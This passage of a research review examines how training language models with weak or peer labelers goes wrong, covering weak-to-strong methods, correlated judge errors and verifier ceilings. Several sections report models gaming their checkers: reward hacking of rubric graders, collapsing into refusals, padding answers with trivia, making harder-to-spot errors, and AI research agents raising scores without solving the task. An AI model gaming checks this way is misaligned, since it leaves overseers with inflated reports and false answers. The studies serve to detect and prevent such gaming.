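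A developer can instead try to predict when the labeler is right. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to do this from the labeler's internal activity as it finished each answer. They trained the network on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test with known answers. They then used it to rate the labeler's answers on other multiple-choice tests of science and everyday knowledge, and trained students only on the highest-rated labels.

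| Student | Labeler's accuracy | Student before training | Random weak labels | Most trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 43.1% | 65.1% | 69.3% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
| OLMo2-13B | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.6% | 72.0% | 78.5% | 80.0% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |

The labeler for the Qwen students was right only about half the time on these tests, but 98% of the labels that the network selected were correct. Training on the selected labels gave results statistically indistinguishable from training on correct labels for five of the eight students, and better results for one. Selecting labels by the labeler's confidence in its own answers was much less useful. For OLMo2-13B, it gave 75.1%, barely better than choosing at random.

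All four students in the table were already far more accurate than their labelers before training. PGR counts that advantage as a gain because it measures from the labeler's accuracy, so OLMo2-13B would have a PGR of 81% without any training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead report the improvement from weak labels as a share of the improvement from correct labels. For OLMo2-13B, that share was 12% with random weak labels and 96% with the selected ones.

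The students probably learned more about how to answer these questions than about new facts. The selected labels cover questions that a model with about a billion parameters or fewer can answer. The students in the table are roughly 7 to 23 times the size of their labelers and likely knew most of those answers already. In the same study's chess experiments, the network mostly selected easier puzzles, and the dataset marked 5% of the selected moves as wrong. Replacing those moves with the dataset's preferred ones made the student slightly worse (43.6% compared with 44.1%), partly because many of the replaced moves were good. The choice of examples evidently mattered more than correcting the last few labels.

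Working up through models of increasing size also gave better results on chess. The largest model solved 48.2% of puzzles when each student labeled puzzles for the next larger one, compared with 44.1% when the smallest model labeled for it directly. But a network trained to judge labels on multiple-choice questions did not work well on chess, so a developer would probably need to train a new one for free-form factual claims, using some correct labels.

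### When the labeler is out of its depth

In the original experiment, the labeler was trained on the same kind of examples that it later labeled. But a labeler of factual claims will often face subjects it was never trained to judge. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this mismatch using images. On ordinary photographs, a labeler with 54.9% accuracy produced a student with 66.8%. When the researchers switched to distorted photographs, the student did worse than its labeler on 11 of the 19 kinds of distortion, which included blur.

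They obtained similar results with wildlife photographs from new camera locations, tissue images from new hospitals and satellite images from new time periods. On average, plain training recovered only 1.8% of the gap. Their remedy, called RAVEN, combines several labelers:

1. The researchers train several labelers on the same data from different random starting points. The labelers perform similarly on familiar images but vary much more on unfamiliar ones.
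2. The student first trains only on images that all the labelers label the same way.
3. It then trains on all the images, using a weighted average of the labels. Training adjusts the weights as well as the student, giving more weight to labelers whose answers fit the student's predictions.

With three labelers, RAVEN recovered 16.1% of the gap, compared with 10.4% for a simple average. It usually gave the most weight to the most accurate labeler, without access to any correct labels. Training first on examples where the labelers agree is important because an untrained student might otherwise favor whichever labeler shares its initial mistakes. The improvement is still modest. With five to seven labelers, the students averaged 53.2% accuracy, compared with 45.6% for a single labeler and 81.2% for a model trained on correct labels.

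Jeon and colleagues also tested medical knowledge, with labelers trained on Indian medical exam questions and students on American ones. The results are hard to interpret because the students did poorly even with correct labels. The larger student, with 70 billion parameters, scored 27.6% with plain weak labels, 27.7% with RAVEN and 36.4% with correct labels.

RAVEN can choose among labelers only where they disagree. If they all label the same misconception as true, it becomes one of the agreed examples that the student trains on from the start.

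### Finding the truth without labels

Some methods dispense with the weaker labeler and look for a set of labels that fit together. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced *internal coherence maximization*, which rests on two requirements. The labels must not contradict each other, so two different answers to the same arithmetic problem can't both be correct. The model must also be able to predict each label from the others. The version designed for large datasets works as follows:

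1. The pretrained model labels every example, and a program resolves any contradictions in favor of the more probable labels.
2. The program divides the examples into groups, keeping examples that could contradict each other together.
3. For each group, a copy of the model trains on the labels of all the other groups and then relabels that group. The program again resolves contradictions.
4. The program combines the new labels and repeats the process.

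This method can change a wrong label because it doesn't fit the pattern formed by labels on other questions, whereas majority voting only compares answers to a single question. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that this method and several related ones have matched training on correct labels. It explains their success by treating the pretrained model as a guide to which sets of labels are plausible.

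Coherent labels can still be false. The claims of astrology support each other fairly well, and a model that has read a lot of astrology could predict some of them from others. EleutherAI similarly notes that after many rounds of its relabeling experiments, a student might settle on whatever distinction is most natural for it, whether or not that was the intended one. Coherence also helps little with isolated facts, such as an author's birthplace, because they are hard to predict from other labels.

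### An automated search for better methods

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better ways to learn from weak labels. Two of the researchers, working at Anthropic, first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, including training on weak labels and a form of label-free elicitation. The labeler was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the task was to predict which chatbot response people preferred. The best of these methods had a PGR of 23%. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached a PGR of 97%.

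That figure is probably too optimistic. The agents could submit unlimited attempts for scoring, and they sometimes found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. The researchers therefore tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks, checking mathematics and checking code. One worked on both, and the other worked only on mathematics. None of the tasks involved factual claims.

One of the most successful methods needs little from the labeler. Without using any labels, it searches the student's internal activity for a distinction that gives consistent answers when two responses swap places. This separates the examples into two sets but doesn't reveal which set contains the right answers, so the method chooses the option that agrees with more of the weak labels. If the student has found the correct distinction, even a 60%-accurate labeler is enough to choose correctly, since its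 labels would match about 600 of 1,000 correct answers and only 400 of the opposite ones. The method then uses the labels again to choose training examples, and had a PGR of 93%.

Another method, with a PGR of 78%, estimates how reliable the labeler is on different kinds of examples and combines each label with the student's prediction. If this were applied to factual claims, the student might give a claim a 30% chance of being true, and the labeler might accept it. If the labeler accepts 80% of true claims of this kind and 30% of false ones, the probability rises to 53%. If it accepts both equally often, the probability stays at 30%.

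Wen and colleagues tried this second method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, which could have been chance. They attribute this result to the pretrained student model, whose preferences between responses were too weak to correct the labels. They had asked it only for a one-word choice between two responses, and suspect that letting it reason first would have drawn out more of its knowledge.

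## Errors that weaker and peer models miss

A labeler can correct only the mistakes it notices. Better models make mistakes that are harder to notice, and different models often make the same mistakes. Both problems exist before the policy starts to adapt to its labeler.

### Stronger models make less visible mistakes

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models answer questions and check one another's answers, for 225 pairings. Each checker wrote out its reasoning and accepted or rejected each answer without seeing the correct answer.

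The checkers caught fewer wrong answers as the answering model improved. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a drop that Gupta and Joshi cite in their survey. The comparison used only problems that every model got wrong at least once, so the drop doesn't simply reflect stronger models failing on harder problems. Most checkers accepted more than 70% of correct answers, and nearly all correct answers from the strongest models.

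Zhou and colleagues attribute the fall to stronger models making fewer surface errors. A weak model often contradicts itself partway through a solution, which gives the checker an easy reason to reject it. A strong model may overlook one case at the start and then reason consistently from there, so the solution looks sound. When the researchers used a separate model to look for surface errors, it found fewer in the work of stronger models.

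This explanation fits long solutions better than single facts. A wrong birth year comes with no reasoning that could contradict it, so a checker working from memory gets no such clue, whichever model made the error. Detection also fell on the study's closest task to factual checking, a set of 1,196 college-level multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subjects. The study didn't test free-form claims or claims about a document.

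More capable checkers were generally more accurate, but not on the hardest questions. On hard mathematics, balanced accuracy leveled off at about 65%, a J of 0.30. On hard reasoning questions in ordinary language, it was below 50%, so J was negative. Checkers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers. In 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems, the checker had made a mistake in its own solution. Similarly, a model that labels facts by first recalling its own answer could reject a correct claim because it recalled the wrong answer.

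A stronger checker may add little when the model it checks is already strong. When used as filters, GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B each raised the strongest models' math scores by at most about 10 points.

### Different models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 four-option questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models chose among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

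Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for these similarities. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reached the same conclusion using a similarity measure that adjusts for accuracy.

Models' errors can overlap even more on specialist facts. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Multiple-choice tests probably exaggerate this overlap, since they offer few wrong answers, some of them especially tempting. On open questions, Tan and colleagues found much less overlap between one Qwen model's repeated errors and those of a larger Llama model.

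Shared errors can make a labeler much less useful without changing its accuracy. Suppose a policy answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and a labeler answers 70 of the same questions correctly. The labeler accepts any answer that matches its own, and when both are wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time.

| | Unrelated errors | Labeler misses every question the policy misses |
|---|---|---|
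| True acceptance rate | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| False acceptance rate | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| J | 0.52 | 0.18 |

The labeler would also underrate the policy, estimating its accuracy at 65% in the first case and 76% in the second. Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The judges underrated models more accurate than themselves and overrated less accurate ones, especially those from the judge's own company.

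### How many votes a panel is worth

A developer might try to outvote these errors by adding judges. The benefit depends on r, the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err together. The average error of n judges varies as much as it would for a smaller number of independent ones:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If nine judges are worth two votes, then 1 + 8r = 4.5, so the correlation r is about 0.44. As the number of judges n grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/r, so even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.3 votes.

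*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found almost exactly this correlation among nine models from seven families. When the models chose the better of two responses, r was 0.44 and the panel was worth 1.99 independent votes. When they judged textual entailment, which means deciding whether one passage supports another, contradicts it or does neither, r was 0.39 and the panel was worth 2.18 independent votes. This second task closely resembles checking a claim against a document.

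The nine-judge panel was right on 72.0% of the entailment items, compared with 71.8% for its best member. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 items, while fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.46.

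Some of these errors may reflect debatable labels, because Kohli treated the most common of 100 human judgments as correct and deliberately included ambiguous items. But on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes.

The number of effective votes doesn't measure how accurate each judge is. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared panels on 400 pairs of responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an error correlation of 0.56 and counted as only 1.41 effective votes, while five small open models counted as 2.77. The majority vote of the three stronger models was still right 93.3% of the time, compared with 70.5% for the five smaller ones. A strong panel can be worth using, but its unanimous agreement is much weaker evidence than the number of judges suggests.

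### The ceiling set by a shared blind spot

Instead of taking a vote, a developer could keep only the claims that every checker accepts. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, shows that a shared blind spot limits this method too. If e is the share of claims that are false and b is the share of those false claims that fool every checker, and if true claims always pass, the error rate can fall no lower than

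eb / (1 − e + eb)

Suppose a policy makes 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false, and every checker misses the same 30 of those. However many checks the developer adds, the 900 true claims and those 30 false ones remain, so 3.2% of the surviving claims are false.

The next table assumes that each of the other 70 false claims has a 30% chance of passing any one check, so a single check accepts 51% of all the false claims. The last column shows what a developer would predict by assuming that every false claim has the same 51% chance of passing each new check.

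| Checks | False claims remaining | Actual error rate | Predicted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| 2 | 36 | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 32 | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 30 | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 30 | 3.2% | 0.01% |

The prediction fails because the false claims that survive early checks are mostly ones that fool checkers. Real checkers also reject some true claims, so extra checks can make the surviving text less accurate. Han shows that this eventually happens if more false claims than true ones almost always pass.

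Training on the checkers' verdicts has a similar limit. A false claim that the checkers miss gets the same reward as a true one, so the verdicts provide no training signal against it.

Han tested the theory only on simulated data, so the results don't establish how large real blind spots are. But Han cites an earlier study in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors when checking themselves, even though they caught the same errors when these came from an outside source.

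### Training on the policy's own mistakes

Shared errors can also do more damage in training than unrelated ones. Suppose a policy earns a reward for matching a peer model's answer key, and the key wrongly gives York as an author's birthplace. If the policy never answers York, all its responses earn 0 and it learns nothing from the question. If it answers York three times in ten, training rewards those answers and reinforces the mistake.

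In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested both cases by training Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems. They replaced some correct labels either with text the model was unlikely to produce or with wrong answers it had just given. The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests and on three tests of science and general academic knowledge.

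| Wrong labels | Mathematics, answers the model doesn't give | Mathematics, the model's own mistakes | Knowledge, answers the model doesn't give | Knowledge, the model's own mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |

Training on the model's own mistakes was more damaging at every noise level, although the difference on mathematics was small at middle noise levels. At 90% noise, training on them lowered the model's scores below their starting values of 24.8 on mathematics and 27.7 on the knowledge tests.

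Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using only its own wrong answers as labels. They first removed the 16% of supposedly wrong labels that were correct or might have been. The model scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than with correct labels, and no better than when rewarded only for formatting its answers properly. Yet it earned 149% more reward than with correct labels, because it was already inclined to give those wrong answers. A rising reward is therefore poor evidence of learning when the labeler shares the model's mistakes.

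Random labels can be more harmful than a model's own mistakes. When Zhu and Kang replaced every answer with a random one, the model ended up worse than when it trained on its own mistakes, and worse than before training. Random errors can be tolerable if some labels are still correct. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports good results after random changes to 60% of the labels, but not to 90%.

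Models also differ in how well they tolerate their own mistakes. Rahman and colleagues replaced correct answers with each model's most common wrong answer. Several models tolerated a fair number of these replacements, but Llama learned the wrong math answers almost as quickly as the correct ones.

All these experiments used answer keys. When a labeler judges the policy's own responses instead, every false acceptance reinforces an existing mistake.

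Yang and colleagues undid some of the harm from wrong labels by replacing a label with the policy's majority answer when that answer stayed the same and became steadily more common. With half the labels wrong, this raised the mathematics score from 35.5 to 41.9. The method works because getting better at mathematics in general helps the policy answer the mislabeled problems correctly. Learning is less likely to carry over in this way between isolated facts.

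### Checkers from other families

Lu and colleagues found that a checker from another family usually helps more than a self-check, but checkers from different families still make correlated errors. In Kohli's panel, errors were only slightly more correlated within a family than between families, and the three most correlated pairs each paired models from different families. A panel with one judge from each of the seven families was equivalent to only 1.93 independent votes. Replacing a copy of the policy with a checker from another family is therefore likely to help more than adding a second or third outside checker.

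Mixing stronger and weaker judges makes a panel's votes more independent. When Hossain, Yousefi and Lim added five small open models to six frontier models, the panel's equivalent number of independent votes rose from 1.88 to 3.83. Its majority accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the 93.3% of the best three-model panel. On a second dataset, on response safety, accuracy rose from 67.3% to 71.3%, the highest of any panel tested. Neither dataset measured factual grounding specifically.

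### Combining weak checkers

More sophisticated ways of combining judges' votes have helped little. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy and estimating their error patterns, but this closed at most 11% of the gap to what independent votes would achieve. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim tested two ways of discounting correlated or biased judges on eight document-checking datasets from LLM-AggreFact, and neither beat a simple majority vote. The second study is the most direct evidence on factual grounding, although each test used only about 140 to 150 examples.

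A majority vote can also be less accurate on factual questions than the best model in it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote sometimes rejected a correct answer. The weaker models probably account for part of the loss. A developer would need some questions with known answers to tell which model was best.

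Ensembles look more useful for choosing among a policy's answers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) tests Weaver, a method that combines the scores of many weak checkers. Curves fitted to its results for an 8-billion-parameter model imply the following accuracy on MMLU-Pro:

| Method | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer | 48% |
| Majority vote over 100 answers | 58% |
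| Simple ensemble of checkers, 100 answers | 68% |
| Weaver, 100 answers | 69% |

Most of the gain over voting came from using the checkers at all. Weaver's way of combining them added only about 1 point, though it added about 3 points on a set of college-level questions. Some of these questions require factual knowledge, but all are multiple-choice.

### Peers who know different things

A peer can also help by knowing things the policy doesn't. In *Be My Tutor*, Byeon, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models based on Qwen3-8B, with each model stronger in a different science. One model criticized the other's answers. The researchers then trained the other model to reproduce the predictions it made after seeing the criticism and one of its own correct solutions. Afterwards, the models swapped roles.

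In all three pairs, both models improved in both subjects. Training each model alone usually helped as well, so most of the gain didn't depend on the peer. Tutoring added between 0.1 and 4.0 points over the better of two solo methods, with an average of 1.4. The training also used known correct answers to identify good solutions, so the peer was not the only source of supervision.

Tutors that lagged too far behind their partners turned correct answers into wrong ones 2.4 times as often as better-matched tutors, so the method excluded their feedback. Even in their stronger subject, the lagging tutors did this 1.4 times as often, so knowing more about one subject was not enough to make a model a safe supervisor in it.

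A developer can estimate before training how much a policy's errors overlap with those of its possible labelers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim used about 100 examples with trusted labels to look for shared errors. Han shows that two verdicts per claim on a sample of false claims are enough to estimate how strongly a single checker's mistakes repeat, provided the claims are the policy's own errors. Estimating the ceiling is harder, because a claim that passes a handful of checks may still fail the next one.

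## What happens when the model learns to satisfy its checker

Training makes a model produce more of whatever its labeler accepts. If the labeler wrongly accepts one kind of false statement, the model can make such statements more and more often, until the error rates measured before training no longer apply.

Suppose that 60% of a policy's responses to one prompt are true, 38% contain ordinary mistakes, and 2% contain a kind of falsehood that the labeler always accepts. The labeler also accepts 90% of the true responses and 10% of the ordinary mistakes. It judges about 88% of the responses correctly, and its J (the true acceptance rate minus the false acceptance rate) is about 0.76. But a true response receives an average reward of 0.9, while the undetected falsehood receives 1. With enough training, nearly all responses contain the falsehood and the labeler's false acceptance rate approaches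 1, while the average reward rises throughout.

If the labeler accepted this kind of falsehood only 80% of the time, true responses would receive a higher reward and eventually replace it. The falsehood would still spread at first, because the average response receives a reward of only about 0.59.

### Random errors and exploitable ones

An *exploitable error* is a labeler mistake that the model being trained can learn to trigger for reward. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared such errors with random ones. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on decimal arithmetic, where they could check every answer and add chosen errors to the verdicts. With correct verdicts, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

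Moderate random errors by the checker mostly delayed learning, as Rad and colleagues' formula predicts. A checker that rejected correct answers with a particular feature also only delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid the feature. A checker that accepted wrong answers with a particular feature did much more damage. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% in a run that stalled and 0.6% in one that collapsed, compared with 85.6% with correct verdicts.

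The outcome depended mainly on how often the policy already showed the rewarded behavior and how well that behavior fitted the real task. Common behaviors led to collapse if they usually went with wrong answers, and to a plateau if they were compatible with correct ones, because the verifier soon accepted nearly everything and left no differences in reward to learn from. Rare behaviors that went with wrong answers tended to die out.

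The verifier's initial error rate poorly predicted how much damage it would do. In one comparison, the verifier that initially accepted fewer wrong answers did more damage, apparently because its errors all pushed the policy's answers in the same direction.

How reliably a behavior earns a reward matters too. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with seven judging models. For each known weakness, they multiplied how often the policy produced the behavior that exploits it by how often the judge accepted that behavior. A behavior that appears in 2% of responses and is accepted 60% of the time has a product of 1.2%, higher than the 0.9% for one that appears in 1% of responses and is accepted 90% of the time. In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the policy first exploited the behavior with the highest product. That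 behavior also had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 of those runs.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not protect it from exploitation. On hard problems, the policy exploited a judge with 97.9% balanced accuracy in all three runs, but exploited a judge with 93.3% in only one. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) had already concluded that a verifier's accuracy doesn't necessarily indicate how well it resists this kind of exploitation.

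Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, and the way GRPO calculates advantages helps explain why. In a group of eight responses, a response gets an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only one the judge accepts, but 0.58 if it is one of six. On a question the policy can rarely answer, a response that fools the judge is often the only one rewarded, so it gets the larger advantage. Questions about obscure facts are likely to create the same situation.

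Policies don't find every weakness, however. The behaviors that Lyu and colleagues studied appeared in only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original model, so they had to train the model to produce them first. Without this preparation, they saw no exploitation in 300 steps. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined errors that already existed in a set of programming tests. Gupta and Joshi report that these errors inflated the training reward by about 8 points but barely changed accuracy on other problems. Exploitation may start more easily in factual writing, because language models already write vague sentences and refuse questions.

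### Saying less, refusing and changing the subject

A model can avoid false claims most easily by making very few claims. Amatya and colleagues measured an extreme case with FAITH, a method that trains on short questions with known answers. Training reduced the average number of claims per biography from 27.6 to 0.6. The trained model had the highest precision of all the models tested (37.4%, up from 35.1% before training), but its biographies contained almost no information. Both training stages had favored one-word answers.

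The usual way to counter this is to reward detail. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues divide the number of supported claims by the total number of claims plus one. A response whose only claim is supported scores 0.5, while one with 20 claims, all supported, scores 0.95. They can also add a bonus that grows with the logarithm of the number of supported claims, so the second supported claim adds much more than the twenty-first.

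In their experiments with preference pairs, they instead controlled length by using only pairs whose responses differed in length by no more than about 10%, because the more accurate response tends to be shorter. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* guards against the opposite problem, overly long responses, with a length penalty and a separate reward for general quality.

The reward favors refusing when a refusal scores higher than an uncertain answer does on average. KnowRL, another method that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model has probability p of being right and the labeler makes no mistakes, answering averages 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points. Answering therefore scores higher than declining only when p is greater than two-thirds.

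An unreliable labeler changes this threshold. With true acceptance rate t and false acceptance rate f, the labeler accepts an answer with probability f + Jp, so answering pays only when

p > (2/3 − f)/J

If t is below two-thirds, the policy would earn more reward by refusing, even when it is certain of the answer. A labeler that rejects many correct but obscure facts because it doesn't recognize them could therefore train a more knowledgeable policy to withhold them.

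In Amatya and colleagues' reproduction, every KnowRL run that used the published learning rate or skipped the initial supervised training collapsed into refusals. A run that kept this initial training avoided the collapse, and its refusal rate was 0.2% near the end. The released KnowRL model still declined to answer most of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Its reported score rose partly because the score excluded refusals.

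Penalizing needless refusals can teach a model to answer questions it should refuse. FAITH samples several answers to estimate whether the model knows a fact, then rewards refusals only when they seem appropriate. In the reproduction, which left out one stage of the method, training cut refusals on SimpleQA from 81.2% of questions to none and raised correct answers from 3.4% to 4.9%. The trained model gave wrong answers to nearly all the questions it had previously refused.

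A model can also pad its answers with safe trivia, as in the reply about Leon Wildes. When Amatya and colleagues retrained a model with Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' reward, 36% of its biographies contained true but irrelevant statements, and responses with more of these statements received higher rewards. The other methods that produced long responses included such statements at least as often, so this reward may not have caused the padding. The relevance reward that worked in the original experiments had little influence in the reproduction, where the factuality reward outweighed it.

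### Vague answers and weak labelers

A model can get credit for a vague answer when the labeler accepts claims that the answer only implies. Suppose a medical answer should state that a drug is unsafe during pregnancy and explain why. A lenient labeler may accept "discuss any pregnancy with your doctor", even though it doesn't say the drug is unsafe or explain why.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how often this kind of mistake occurs during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions. Each question came with a list of criteria, and a labeler decided which ones each answer met. GPT-4o-mini was the weak labeler and GPT-OSS-120B the strong one. Three frontier models from different companies regraded the answers but did not influence training.

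The researchers looked at the criteria that the labeler newly credited at checkpoints 25 steps apart. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three frontier models rejected it.

| Subject | Labeler | Agreement with the frontier models before training | Newly credited criteria that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | 82.9% | 39% → 65% |
| Medicine | Strong | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
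| Science | Weak | 75.8% | 63% → 75% |
| Science | Strong | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The difference between the weak and strong labelers was much larger during training than before it. Before training, 10.3% of the weak labeler's verdicts on medical answers were wrong acceptances, compared with 4.8% of the strong labeler's. Over the four training runs, the weak labeler gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one.

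In about 35% of the wrong credits, the answer implied or left out something it should have stated. In another 36%, it met only part of a criterion, and in the rest it made a related but different point. The proportions were similar for both labelers, so the stronger one made the same kinds of mistakes, but fewer of them.

The harm also appeared on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. The score of the policy trained with the weak labeler peaked at step 200, and the policy had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong labeler was still improving at the end. The share of wrong credits also rose when the researchers used the weak labeler to train policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

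These results are good evidence that a weaker labeler can be more dangerous than its initial accuracy suggests. They don't directly test a labeler weaker than the model it supervises, since GPT-4o-mini was probably at least as capable as the 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers also ran each configuration only once.

Even the strong labeler did not make the medical answers more accurate. When the frontier models compared answers without the criteria, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of questions. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85. About 90% of the weight in the criteria was for including something, and only 9% was for avoiding errors or other faults. The policy learned to write longer answers that covered more points and contained more false claims. A better labeler can't fix this if the criteria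 it applies barely address false claims.

*Overoptimization* occurs when the labeler's score keeps rising while the real quality of the responses stalls or falls. Gupta and Joshi credit a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton with the finding that learned reward models are vulnerable to it. Evidence on the size of the labeler is less consistent. In Plesner and colleagues' more recent programming experiment, the 4-billion-parameter labeler showed this pattern, while the 30-billion-parameter one mostly did not.

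A larger checker can still be exploited. Gupta and Joshi describe a 2026 study in which policies exploited ordinary labelers of every size tested. Labelers that reasoned before judging were harder to exploit, but policies trained with them learned to write responses that also fooled the stronger judge used for evaluation. In older tests, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of responses with no real content, and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. These rates measure weaknesses before training and don't show which ones a policy would learn to exploit.

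### False details that are hard to check

A policy may make fewer mistakes overall while its remaining mistakes become harder to notice. Pang, Ye and colleagues studied this in vision-language models (*More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, 2026). The weak checkers they measured were people, not models.

The researchers built a set of 2,728 items, each pairing an image with a question. Five volunteers judged each statement, with 20 seconds to decide whether it matched the image. A hallucination was *obvious* if at least four of the five judged the statement correctly. It was *elusive* if at most two did, or if three did but the median response took more than 12 seconds. For example, describing a cloudy sky as cloudless is obvious, while wrongly calling a boat wooden may be elusive because its material is hard to see. The set contains 1,114 items with obvious hallucinations, 715 with elusive ones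 and 899 with none.

The researchers first trained three models for accuracy alone, using reference answers to decide which responses were correct. They then trained the same models with an added penalty for wrong answers:

penalty = λ × (1 − share of people who judged the item correctly)

The coefficient λ scales the penalty. If λ is 1, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.8 on an item that one person in five judged correctly and 0.2 on an item that four in five judged correctly. Training raised λ when the policy made too many errors on difficult items and lowered it otherwise.

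| Model | Elusive items correct before training | After accuracy-only training | With the added penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 27.9% | 44.5% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37.9% | 58.9% | 64.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 32.7% | 56.8% | 65.1% |

The penalty raised accuracy on the elusive items by 5.78 to 9.72 points compared with accuracy-only training. Overall accuracy also rose slightly for all three models.

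Pang and colleagues then collected 100 hallucinated sentences from each version of the LLaVA model and asked ten people to judge them without knowing which version produced each one. People detected 70% of the untrained model's hallucinations, 60% of those left after accuracy-only training, and 77.2% of those left after training with the penalty. They also took longest to judge the hallucinations from the accuracy-only model. This test covered only one model, and with 100 sentences per version, some of the differences may be due to chance.

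A model's remaining errors can become harder to spot even if the policy doesn't learn to deceive anyone. Accuracy-only training removed about 58% of the LLaVA model's errors on obvious items but only 36% on elusive ones, so the errors that remained were harder to spot. The training used reference answers, so it penalized both kinds of error. If a weak labeler had supplied the rewards, the errors it missed would have earned full credit, and the shift toward hard-to-spot errors would probably have been larger.

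A developer could adapt the penalty by measuring how often a weaker labeler, rather than a person, misses each kind of error. The developer would still need correct answers for a sample of items, to identify the mistakes before penalizing them.

### How well the defenses work

Collecting fresh feedback each round, as RLAIF-V does, keeps the training data relevant to the policy's current mistakes. But it doesn't stop the policy from exploiting the labeler, because the same labeler will accept the same kind of false statement in every round. Egashira et al. and Mahmoud et al. both collected new verdicts throughout training, and their policies still exploited the labelers. Fresh feedback can even speed up the exploitation by rewarding each new response in which the labeler misses a false statement.

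Checking the policy's current outputs is a better way to notice the problem. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) graded the same responses with both the training labeler and a stronger judge from another model family every 20 steps. It tracked the gap between the two scores and the share of credits that the stronger judge rejected. A labeler that is always 5 points too generous produces a constant gap, so a widening gap is the sign of exploitation. The check works only if the stronger judge doesn't share the labeler's blind spots.

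Mahmoud and colleagues also developed a check that needs no other judge. The policy writes answers while it can see the grading criteria, and the researchers measure how much less probable those answers become when it can't. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. In all four runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the frontier models' scores. The weak labeler's own scores kept rising almost to the end, so they couldn't be used to decide when to stop. However, the check requires a written list of criteria, which factual training often lacks.

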